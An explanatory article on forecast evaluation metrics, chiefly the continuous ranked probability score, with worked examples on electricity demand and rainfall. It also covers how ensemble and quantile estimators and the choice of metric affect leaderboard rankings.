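# The continuous ranked probability score, point-forecast metrics, and the choice of one declared metric for forecasting leaderboards

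## Forecasts, outcomes and scores

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what later happened and scores them by a numerical rule, which depends on the form of the forecast. For single-number forecasts, a point metric such as the mean absolute error measures how far the forecasts fell from the outcomes. A forecast that gives a whole probability distribution needs a rule that compares a distribution with a single value. One of the most common is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Weather services, electricity companies, epidemiologists and machine-learning developers use both kinds of metric to rank competing systems.

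### One quantity, four kinds of forecast

The simplest forecast of a town's electricity demand at six o'clock tomorrow evening is a single number, such as 500 megawatts (MW). This is called a point forecast. *Probabilistic electric load forecasting* (Hong and Fan, 2016) reports that research and industry practice in this field concentrated on point forecasts for more than a century. It says that probabilistic forecasts became important only in the decade before its publication, as market competition, ageing infrastructure and renewable generation changed what planners needed. The number 500 alone is of limited use to a network operator who must decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve, because the point forecast could be the same whether demand of 560 MW was extremely rare or likely every other week.

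A predictive distribution distinguishes the two cases. It gives a probability for every possible range of the outcome and is usually written as a cumulative distribution function, F. For any level z, F(z) is the probability that demand will be z or less. Suppose the forecaster's distribution is normal (bell-shaped), with a mean of 500 MW and a standard deviation of 30 MW. Then F(500) is 0.5, F(530) is about 0.84 and F(550) is about 0.95, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of demand above 550 MW. F rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, most steeply where outcomes are most likely.

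Reading the same curve from probability to level gives the quantiles. The 90% quantile is the level that demand has a 90% chance of not exceeding, here about 538 MW. The 10% quantile is about 462 MW, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 500 MW. The 10% and 90% quantiles bound an 80% prediction interval. Many systems publish only a list of quantiles, such as the nine from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%. These nine numbers take little storage and don't require the forecaster to assume a particular shape for the curve, but they don't show how probability is distributed below the lowest quantile or above the highest.

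An ensemble is a set of possible outcomes. Weather centres produce one by running an atmospheric model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If the town's forecaster feeds five such runs into a model of demand, the results might be 460, 485, 500, 510 and 545 MW. Treating the five members as equally likely turns the ensemble into a distribution whose F is a step function that rises by 1/5 at each member, so F(500) is 3/5.

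### Grading a single number

Suppose that demand on three evenings is 510, 500 and 530 MW, and that a system, call it A, had forecast 500, 510 and 490 MW. Its errors, outcome minus forecast, are 10, −10 and 40. Write yᵢ for the outcomes, xᵢ for the point forecasts and n for their number. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs and takes the average:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ| = (10 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 20 MW

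The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which brings the result back to megawatts:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² ) = √( (100 + 100 + 1600) / 3 ) ≈ 24.5 MW

Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. The one 40 MW miss makes up two thirds of the sum of absolute errors used in the MAE and almost nine tenths of the sum of squared errors used in the RMSE.

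Both metrics are in the units of the data, which is convenient for one town and awkward for a thousand. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of an MAE of 15. That is excellent for a series that averages about 2,000 and poor for one that averages 30. Worse, in a plain average over many series the large ones swamp the small ones, so a system could do badly on most of the series and still come out ahead. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) deals with this by dividing each error by the outcome:

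MAPE = (100/n) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ| / |yᵢ| = (1.96 + 2.00 + 7.55) / 3 ≈ 3.8%

Division causes its own trouble. When an outcome is zero the percentage error does not exist, and when an outcome is close to zero the percentage can be enormous. These are not exotic cases. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried simple forecasting methods on three real series, among them Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant, and found that many established measures came out infinite or undefined. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the MAE by Q, the average error that a "naïve" forecast, which simply repeats the last observed value, would have made on the T observations available before the test:

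MASE = MAE / Q, where Q = (1/(T − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|

If demand on the four evenings before the test was 490, 515, 480 and 510 MW, it changed by 25, 35 and 30 MW from one evening to the next. Q is then 30 MW, and system A's MASE is 20 / 30 ≈ 0.67.

A MASE below 1 means that the errors were smaller, on average, than those of the naïve forecast on past data. A value above 1 does not necessarily mean that the method is poor, because the numerator may cover forecasts many steps ahead while Q always covers a single step. *Error measures* cites sophisticated, competitive methods with values of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines a seasonal version in which Q compares each observation with the one a full season earlier. For daily demand with a weekly pattern, that is the same day of the previous week. Forecasters often compute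 Q from the test period by mistake. The result is still a defensible metric, but two teams can publish different numbers under the same name, so an organiser who declares "MASE" also needs to specify how Q is computed.

All four formulas average over several forecasts because one error is not enough to tell a bad method from bad luck. Even the best available system may miss by 40 MW on an evening with a power cut or a televised final. Over many evenings such accidents tend to even out, so the average better reflects the quality of the method. The average may run over evenings, horizons (one day ahead, two days ahead) or different series, but it compares two systems fairly only if both have forecast the same outcomes. Three evenings are far too few for a reliable comparison and serve here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

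### Grading a distribution

Distributions are harder to grade, because we observe only a single outcome and never the true distribution. Suppose demand turns out to be 560 MW. The normal distribution above gave a probability of about 2.3% to demand that high, so either the forecast was poor or this was the one evening in 44 when demand would be that high. The outcome alone can't settle which. An outcome of 500 MW, the middle of the distribution, would be no more conclusive, since it is equally compatible with a distribution half as wide or twice as wide. A single observation can never show a distribution to be right, and it can show one to be wrong only if the forecaster had declared that outcome impossible. In the framework of *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), the true distribution "remains hypothetical", and an evaluation can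 use only the pairs of forecasts and outcomes.

Many pairs of forecasts and outcomes make it possible to assess calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, demand should exceed the forecaster's 90% quantile on about one evening in ten. The number of evenings needed to detect a failure depends on its size. In an example from *Error measures*, a forecaster issues 100 intervals, each meant to contain the outcome with 95% probability, but only 90 do. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gives 5.26 against a critical value of 3.84, so chance would not readily explain the shortfall. With 18 hits from 20 intervals, which is also 90%, the statistic is only about 1.05 and the test does not detect the shortfall.

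Calibration is not enough, though. A forecaster can reach 80% coverage by issuing four absurdly wide intervals and then one absurdly narrow one. A more respectable way to be calibrated and unhelpful is to report the same distribution every evening, built from all past evenings, and to ignore tomorrow's weather. Gneiting and colleagues simulated this. Their program drew a mean at random 10,000 times, and each time drew an outcome from a normal distribution around that mean. The "ideal" forecaster knew the current mean. The "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run spread of outcomes and issued the same wide distribution every time. Both passed the usual test:

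| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Average width of those intervals | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The difference lies in sharpness, which is how concentrated the distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it before the outcomes arrive. Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, since a forecaster can be as sharp as they like by being overconfident. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose making the distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Their simulation also included two forecasters whose distributions contained deliberate biases that the standard calibration histogram did not reveal. These two had CRPS values of 0.61 and 0.63, between those of the ideal and the climatological forecaster.

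A ranking needs one number that takes account of both properties, and it needs a number that forecasters cannot improve by misreporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with that second quality proper. Write S(F, y) for the penalty when the forecast is F and the outcome is y. The score is proper if, whenever the outcome Y really follows a distribution G,

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every alternative forecast F,

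where E denotes the expected value. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F is G itself. So a forecaster who believes G can do no better, in expectation, than to report G.

Some simple scores fail this condition. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 25% chance that demand will exceed 520 MW. Let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and let the penalty be |p − y|, the gap between the stated probability p and y. An honest report of 25% has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, while a report of 0% has an expected penalty of only 0.25. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming a certainty they do not have. Squaring the gap fixes this. The expected penalty is then 0.1875 for the honest report and still 0.25 for the report of 0%, and no other report does as well as the honest one. The squared version is called the Brier score, after Glenn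 Brier. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a rule that a forecaster could not exploit by being dishonest. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

The inequality appears in both directions in the literature. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better, while most later work treats them as penalties. Under either convention, propriety concerns expected scores, so a careless forecast can beat a careful one on a given evening, and often will over a short run of evenings.

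### From scores to a leaderboard

A forecasting leaderboard is a table, usually public, that ranks forecasting systems by their scores. The organiser sets tasks, each a dataset with a fixed horizon and evaluation rule, and collects forecasts from the entrants. The organiser then scores the forecasts against the outcomes, aggregates the scores, for instance by taking each entrant's mean score or average rank over all tasks, and sorts the entrants by the result.

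The choice of metric can determine which system ranks first. Suppose a second system, B, forecast 488, 522 and 508 MW for the same three evenings, missing by 22 MW each time.

| Metric | System A (errors 10, −10, 40) | System B (errors 22, −22, 22) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 20.0 MW | 22.0 MW |
| RMSE | 24.5 MW | 22.0 MW |
| MAPE | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| MASE | 0.67 | 0.73 |

System A wins on three metrics and B wins on RMSE. If the town can cover a shortfall of 22 MW cheaply but has to cut off customers at 40 MW, B is the better system even though it wins on fewer metrics. The ranking can still depend on the metric when entrants submit distributions and are judged by a proper score. A perfect forecaster would come first under any strictly proper score, but real entrants are all imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even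 with unlimited data.

Anyone who runs a leaderboard must therefore decide whether to score a single number or a whole distribution, and by which metric. The organiser should fix that choice before the forecasts arrive, even though it would be easy to compute a dozen metrics afterwards and publish them all, because an organiser who had already seen the table above could put either system first and give a respectable reason for it. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, lists specifying the criteria in advance and obtaining a large sample of errors among the commonly accepted procedures for testing forecasting methods. *Forecast Quality* advises choosing one primary metric that matches the costs of the forecast's user and keeping the others for sanity checks.

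## What the CRPS measures

Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as the most popular score in meteorology for forecasts of a single continuous quantity. It has the same units as the outcome, so readers can compare a mean CRPS of 17 MW with an MAE of 24 MW. A ranking by CRPS reflects both how far the forecast probability lay from the outcomes and how widely the forecasters spread it.

### Origin

Early scoring rules were mostly for discrete forecasts, such as the probability of rain or of each of several categories. In *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1976) developed families of rules for continuous quantities. They were interested in elicitation, or getting an expert to state probabilities that a decision model can use, and had already written about it in a 1973 research report, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*.

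*The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, describes how to build a score for a whole distribution from a proper score for yes/no forecasts. For every threshold z, the distribution gives a probability F(z) that the outcome will be at most z, which is a yes/no forecast. The construction scores the forecast at each threshold and adds up the results. If it uses the Brier score and weights every threshold equally, the total is the CRPS.

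The CRPS takes its name from the ranked probability score, an older score for ordered categories. Suppose demand can be low, medium or high, and it turns out high. One forecaster put all the probability on low and another put it all on medium. The Brier score, summed over the three categories, is 2 for both, although medium is closer to high. The ranked probability score uses cumulative probabilities instead ("low", "medium or lower", "high or lower") and is 2 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second. The CRPS extends this score to a continuous scale by replacing the sum over categories with an integral.

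The CRPS is usually credited to Matheson and Winkler, but in slides from 2004 Gneiting called its origins "unclear" and also listed papers by Staël von Holstein (1977) and Unger (1985). Gneiting and Raftery, whose 2004 report became a journal article in 2007, gave two reasons for scoring the cumulative distribution function rather than the probability density. First, some useful forecasts have no ordinary density. A rainfall forecast, for example, usually assigns positive probability to exactly zero millimetres. Second, the density-based scores they reviewed give no credit for probability placed close to the outcome but not on it.

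### Three formulas for one score

The definition is an integral over all possible values z of the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The symbol 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Plotted against z, it is a step function that jumps at the outcome, the curve that a forecaster who knew the outcome in advance would draw. The formula squares the vertical gap between this curve and the forecast curve, then integrates the square over the whole axis.

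Suppose a forecaster considers 8, 10 and 15 mm of rain equally likely, and 12 mm falls. F is 0 below 8 and rises by a third at each of the three values. The two curves coincide below 8 and above 15, which leaves three stretches:

| Range of z (mm) | F(z) | Step at 12 | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 to 12 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 2 | 0.889 |
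| 12 to 15 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 3 | 0.333 |

The contributions add up to a CRPS of 1.444 mm. The score depends on how far the forecast values are from the observed 12 mm, even though the forecaster gave 12 mm no probability. If the highest forecast value had been 25 mm instead of 15 mm, the last stretch would have been 13 mm wide instead of 3 mm, and the score would have risen to 2.556 mm.

An equivalent formula uses only distances between numbers:

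CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The expression is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws, which measures the forecast's spread. In the rainfall example, the three values lie 4, 2 and 3 mm from the outcome, an average of 3 mm. Two independent draws give nine equally likely pairs. Three pair a value with itself, at distance 0, and the other six have distances of 2, 2, 5, 5, 7 and 7 mm. The average over all nine is 28/9 mm, and half of that is about 1.556 mm. The score is therefore 3 − 1.556 = 1.444 mm, as before. This calculation treats the three values as the forecast itself. If they were a sample from a smoother distribution, estimating that distribution's CRPS would need a correction.

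The two formulas agree for a simple reason. A step at x and a step at y differ only between x and y, where they differ by 1, so |x − y| equals the integral of (1{x ≤ z} − 1{y ≤ z})². Replacing x by the random draw X and averaging gives

E|X − y| = ∫ (F(z) − 2F(z)·1{y ≤ z} + 1{y ≤ z}) dz

The same argument for two draws gives ½ E|X − X′| = ∫ (F(z) − F(z)²) dz. Subtracting this integral from the first leaves an integral of F(z)² − 2F(z)·1{y ≤ z} + 1{y ≤ z}, which equals (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})², the squared difference in the definition.

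The rainfall example also shows why the CRPS squares the gap between the two curves. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, published in 2025 by ECMWF (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts), pictures the score as the area between the curves, which is useful but slightly wrong. In the example, that area is 2/3 + 4/3 + 1 = 3 mm, which is just the average distance E|X − y|, with no allowance for spread. A forecaster scored on the area would do best, in expectation, to put all the probability on the median and hide any doubt. Squaring the gap removes that incentive, as it does in the Brier score.

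The remaining formula works through the quantiles. It uses the quantile loss, also called pinball loss, which is an absolute error with different prices for the two directions. For a forecast q of the quantile at level α, the loss is α(y − q) if the outcome is above q and (1 − α)(q − y) if it is not. Take the town's 90% quantile of 538 MW. An outcome 22 MW above it costs 0.9 × 22 = 19.8, while an outcome 22 MW below costs only 2.2. The CRPS is twice this loss, integrated over all levels:

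CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QL_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα

where QL_α is the quantile loss at level α and F⁻¹(α) is the forecast's quantile at that level. In the rainfall example the quantile is 8 for levels up to 1/3, 10 for levels from there to 2/3, and 15 above that. The doubled losses over these ranges come to 0.444, 0.667 and 0.333, and the total is again 1.444.

The definition divides the region between the curves into vertical strips, while the quantile formula divides it into horizontal ones. The quantile formula has a factor of 2 because F(z)² is the integral of 2α from 0 to F(z). *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019) includes this factor. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) omits it, which, with the loss defined as above, gives 0.722 for the rainfall example. Comparing an average quantile loss from one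 leaderboard with a CRPS from another therefore requires knowing whether the organisers doubled the loss.

### Absolute error and Brier score as special cases

A degenerate forecast is a point forecast treated as a distribution, with all its probability on one value x. Its F steps from 0 to 1 at x. The gap between F and the observation's step function is 1 between x and y and 0 everywhere else. Squaring the gap doesn't change it, so it integrates to a CRPS of |x − y|. The expectation formula gives the same result, because every draw equals x and the spread term is zero. The mean CRPS of a set of point forecasts is therefore their MAE. Gneiting and Raftery concluded that the CRPS offers a direct way to compare point forecasts with distributional forecasts.

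For a yes/no outcome, the CRPS equals the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability that the event happens and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. F is 0 below zero, 1 − p from 0 up to 1, and 1 from there on. If the event happens, the outcome's step is at 1, and the gap between F and the step is 1 − p over the interval from 0 to 1. If it does not happen, the step is at 0 and the gap is p. The interval has width 1, so the integral of the squared gap is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not.

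The CRPS of a yes/no outcome is therefore the Brier score, and the CRPS of a continuous outcome adds up the Brier scores at every threshold. The town's normal distribution, with mean 500 MW and standard deviation 30 MW, gives demand a 75% chance of staying at or below 520 MW. If demand turns out to be 510 MW, the squared gap at that threshold is about 0.06. If it is 560 MW, the squared gap is about 0.56. Because the CRPS combines the squared gaps at all thresholds, it does not show whether a forecaster was good at the particular threshold where the town runs short of capacity.

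### Why the honest forecast has the best expected score

Let G be the distribution that the outcome Y really follows, and F any forecast. At a fixed threshold z, the quantity 1{Y ≤ z} is 1 with probability G(z) and 0 with probability 1 − G(z). The expected squared gap at that threshold is therefore

G(z)(F(z) − 1)² + (1 − G(z))F(z)² = (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z))

Both sides multiply out to F(z)² − 2F(z)G(z) + G(z). Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected score:

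E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz

The forecaster cannot change the integral of G(1 − G), which depends only on how uncertain the outcome is. The integral of (F − G)² is never negative, and it is zero exactly when F = G. Distribution functions are continuous from the right, so if two of them differ at a point, they also differ over a short interval to its right, which makes the integral positive. Reporting G is therefore the only way to minimize the expected score, as strict propriety requires.

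The argument holds only if the distributions have finite means. The integral of G(1 − G) equals half the expected distance between two independent outcomes, which is infinite if G has no finite mean. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no finite mean. If outcomes followed it, every forecast would have the same infinite expected score, and forecasters would gain nothing by being honest. The score would still be proper, but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) attaches the same condition to the expectation formula. For a Cauchy forecast, both terms of that formula are infinite and their difference is undefined, although the integral in the definition is finite. The condition makes no practical difference for electricity demand or rainfall, which have physical upper limits.

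Waghmare and Ziegel call the integral of (F − G)² the divergence of the score and the integral of G(1 − G) its entropy. The divergence of the CRPS is symmetric, so forecasting F when the true distribution is G raises the expected score above its minimum by as much as forecasting G when the true distribution is F. Many proper scores do not have this symmetry.

### What honest spread is worth

A forecaster can get the centre of a distribution right and its width wrong. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the forecast is a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation s. The difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is then normal with variance 1 + s², and the difference between two draws from the forecast has variance 2s². The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation,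 so the expectation formula becomes

E CRPS = √(1 + s²) · √(2/π) − s/√π

| Forecast spread s | Expected distance to the outcome | Half the expected distance between draws | Expected CRPS | MAE of the central value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 0.798 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 | 0.798 |
| 1 (the true spread) | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.656 | 0.798 |

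All four forecasters have the same MAE because they name the same central value. The CRPS is lowest for the one who reports the true spread, 29% below the score of the point forecast. For the town, where one standard deviation is 30 MW, the four expected scores are 23.9, 18.3, 16.9 and 19.7 MW. The 0.564 in the third row is also why the ideal forecaster in the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, who knew the mean and the standard deviation of 1, averaged 0.56.

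An entrant cannot lower the expected score by submitting an overly wide distribution, even though the formula subtracts spread. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* explains that this is because the score is proper. In the table, going from s = 1 to s = 2 increases the subtracted term by 0.564 but increases the expected distance to the outcome by 0.656. The minimum is exactly at s = 1 because the formula subtracts half the expected distance between draws. If it subtracted none of that distance, the best choice would be s = 0. If it subtracted all of it, a forecaster could lower the expected score without limit by widening the distribution.

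However, the CRPS penalises errors in spread surprisingly little. Forecasting half the true standard deviation raises the expected score by 0.046, and forecasting double raises it by 0.092. A forecast with the right centre must be about 2.8 times too wide to score as badly as the central value alone. Two entrants with similar mean CRPS can therefore report very different amounts of uncertainty.

The true distribution of the town's demand scores better on average than the point forecast of 500 MW, but not on every evening. If demand is exactly 500 MW, the point forecast scores 0 and the normal distribution scores 7.0 MW. If demand is 560 MW, the point forecast scores 60 MW and the distribution scores 43.6 MW. The point forecast does better when demand is within about 8 MW of 500 MW, which happens on roughly one evening in five, and the distribution does better on the others.

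### Splitting the mean score

A mean CRPS of 16.9 MW does not reveal why it is not lower. The propriety proof separates avoidable from unavoidable error, but it does so with the true distribution G, which nobody observes. Statisticians therefore use a substitute that needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, trace the idea to work on yes/no forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s. It divides the mean score into three parts:

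mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the mean CRPS of a forecast that always issues the same distribution, made up of all the outcomes in the evaluation period. It equals half the average distance between two randomly chosen outcomes. It measures how difficult the task is and is the same for all entrants who forecast the same outcomes.

The other two parts depend on recalibration, a statistical correction made with hindsight. For example, if outcomes exceeded a forecaster's 90% quantiles 30% of the time, recalibration would raise those quantiles. Miscalibration is how much this correction lowers the mean CRPS. Discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecasts' mean CRPS is than that of the single fixed distribution, and it measures how well the forecaster told high outcomes from low ones. Low miscalibration and high discrimination are both good.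 Someone who issues the fixed distribution every day scores zero on both.

Arnold and colleagues applied the split to one-day-ahead forecasts of daily rainfall at Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016, made with ECMWF's ensemble of 52 model runs. The forecasts had a mean CRPS of 0.75 mm, and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm. Recalibration lowered the mean CRPS to 0.41 mm, so miscalibration was 0.34 mm and discrimination was 0.80 mm, and 0.34 − 0.80 + 1.21 = 0.75. The raw ensemble was good at distinguishing wet days from dry ones, but almost half of its mean score came from errors in the probabilities that could have been corrected in hindsight.

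How much of the score counts as miscalibration depends heavily on the method of recalibration. Arnold and colleagues compared five methods on these same forecasts. Their discrimination values follow from the other figures:

| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach: ranks of the outcomes within the ensemble | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Brier scores, one threshold at a time | 0.16 | 0.62 |
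| Quantile losses, one level at a time | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic: whole distributions, order preserved | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Candille and Talagrand: identical forecasts grouped together | 0.75 | 1.21 |

The last row shows what goes wrong when recalibration is too flexible. Candille and Talagrand's method replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes on all days that had the same forecast. Although this is right in theory, no two ensemble forecasts are identical in practice, so each group contains one day, the "corrected" forecast is the outcome itself, and the entire CRPS counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues' isotonic method avoids this by requiring that if one forecast places its probability on consistently higher values than another, its corrected version may not be lower than the other's. Among all corrections that respect this order, the method uses the one with the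 lowest mean CRPS.

Dimitriadis and Puke object that isotonic methods are still prone to overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data. They recommend a simple linear correction, but they developed it for point forecasts such as means and quantiles, not whole distributions. The Frankfurt figure of 0.34 is therefore best treated as one method's estimate. The mean CRPS of 0.75 doesn't depend on the choice of method, which is a good reason to rank by mean CRPS and use its components for diagnosis.

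The split can help diagnose why forecasts score as they do. Arnold and colleagues found that the mean CRPS of rainfall forecasts at four European cities rose as the horizon lengthened from one day to five, because discrimination fell. They also found that, among statistical methods for correcting the raw ensemble, those that assumed a fixed shape for the distribution discriminated better, while more flexible methods were better calibrated.

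A better-calibrated model can have a worse total score. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two models that forecast the variance of daily returns on a stock-index future from 2008 to 2022, using a loss function suited to variances in place of the CRPS. The model that used price movements within each day had the better mean score, 1.775 against 2.522. A standard test nevertheless rejected its calibration but not its rival's, so ranking the two by calibration alone would have put the less accurate model first. Its miscalibration added only 0.034 to its score, against 0.000 for its rival, which was far less than it gained from better discrimination, 6.732 against 5.951.

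The score also has to suit the split into three parts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) applies this split to forecasts of extreme weather, using a squared error that gives extra weight to extreme values. It disregards the parts of another score, which counts only cases where an extreme event occurred, because selecting cases by their outcome makes the parts meaningless.

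## Computing the CRPS from samples and quantiles

The CRPS is defined using the whole function F. The integral has an exact solution for the normal and many other standard distributions, but entrants often submit only a finite ensemble or a short list of quantiles, and the organiser has to estimate the score from those. The estimators in use give different results, so the same forecasts can earn a "CRPS" of 15 MW on one leaderboard and 18 MW on another. An organiser who declares the CRPS as the primary metric therefore also has to declare how to compute it.

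### Two ways to score an ensemble

Take the five-member ensemble from the first section (460, 485, 500, 510 and 545 MW) and suppose demand is 530 MW. The members lie 36 MW from the outcome on average. From this the score subtracts half the average distance between two draws, and there are two ways to take that average:

plain estimator = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1 / 2m²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1 / 2m(m − 1)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

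Here m is the number of members, and the double sums run over all ordered pairs. In the example, the distances between members add up to 780 MW. The plain estimator divides this sum by 50 and gives 36 − 15.6 = 20.4 MW. The fair CRPS divides it by 40 and gives 36 − 19.5 = 16.5 MW.

The plain estimator includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. When the members are a sample from a smoother distribution, these zeros make the spread look too small. Suppose the members and the outcome are all independent draws from one distribution, which makes the ensemble calibrated, and let D be the expected distance between two such draws. The average distance to the outcome then has expectation D. Of the m² pairs, m have distance zero and the other m(m − 1) have expected distance D, so

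E(plain estimator) = D − (m − 1)D / 2m = (D/2)(1 + 1/m)

E(fair CRPS) = D − D/2 = D/2

The exact expected CRPS of the underlying distribution is also D/2. The plain estimator therefore multiplies a calibrated ensemble's expected score by 1 + 1/m, making it 10% worse with 10 members and 2% worse with 50. For the town's normal distribution, whose expected CRPS is 16.9 MW, the plain scores would be 18.6 and 17.3 MW. Two entrants using the same model could therefore score 8% apart because one ran 50 members and the other ran 10.

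Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, in *On the effect of ensemble size* (2008), showed more generally that, even without calibration, the excess is the expected distance between two members divided by 2m, as long as the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The excess depends on the ensemble's spread and not on the outcomes, so an entrant can reduce it by making the ensemble narrower. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), calls a score fair if random draws from the true distribution get the best expected score, which is distinct from fairness between entrants. The plain CRPS is not fair in this sense. For normal outcomes and 10 random members, the best spread under the plain estimator is about 0.83 times the true one, although it improves the expected score by less than 1% over draws from the true distribution. With two members, the best spread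 is only 0.38 times the true one, and the improvement is 12%.

The choice of estimator depends on what the leaderboard should grade. People who receive 10 members have to make decisions with those 10, so the Python library scoringrules scores the members as issued by default (*Ensemble forecasts*). The R package by Jordan and colleagues has the same default. The fair CRPS suits a comparison of the models behind the ensembles. Researchers are split. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) uses the plain estimator with 10 members, while *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair one so that ensemble size does not matter. A difference of up to about 10% between their CRPS values could come from the estimators rather than from skill.

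*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the fair CRPS is fair only if the ensemble members behave like independent draws from one distribution. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a weather model, rejects the fair CRPS because the model's forecasts start from a limited set of estimates of the current atmosphere. A larger ensemble would have to reuse these estimates, and the fair estimator does not account for the reuse.

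Choosing the members deliberately also breaks the assumption. Ferro cites a proof that the plain estimator rewards an m-member ensemble for placing its members at the quantiles (i − ½)/m, which for five members means 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For the town, these five quantiles have an expected plain score of 17.3 MW, against 20.3 MW for five random draws. This affects a comparison in *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) between a 10-member benchmark and a 200-member ensemble. Because the members were not exchangeable, the paper replaced the 200 with 10 of their quantiles to equalize the sizes. But 10 well-placed quantiles of a calibrated normal forecast score about 17.0 MW in the town's units, the same as 200 random members, while 10 random members score 18.6 MW, so the adjustment probably preserved most of the larger ensemble's advantage.

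### Quantile grids

For entrants who submit quantiles, the organiser replaces the integral over all levels with an average over K of them:

CRPS ≈ (2/K) Σ QL_α(q_α, y)

where q_α is the submitted quantile at level α and the sum runs over the K levels. With levels at (i − ½)/K, this is exactly the plain estimator for an ensemble of K members. Most leaderboards use other levels. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, use nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, a comparison of forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, uses 21: every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, plus 0.01 and 0.99. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected epidemic forecasts from many teams, asked for 23, adding 0.025 and 0.975 to those 21.

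The three grids give different scores to the same forecast. For a normal distribution with the correct mean and spread, the expected quantile loss at each level is the standard deviation times the height of the standard normal curve at that quantile. For the town this gives:

| Levels | Expected score (MW) | Difference from the exact CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| All (exact CRPS) | 16.9 | |
| 9, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 18.5 | +9% |
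| 21, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 16.2 | −4% |
| 23, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 15.1 | −11% |

Quantile losses are largest near the median and small in the tails. The nine-level grid omits the small tail losses, so its average is too high. The longer grids have extra levels in the tails and weight them the same as the others, so their averages are too low. Adding levels can therefore make the approximation worse. Weighting each level by the share of the probability scale it represents would bring the 21-level and 23-level scores within 0.3% of the exact value.

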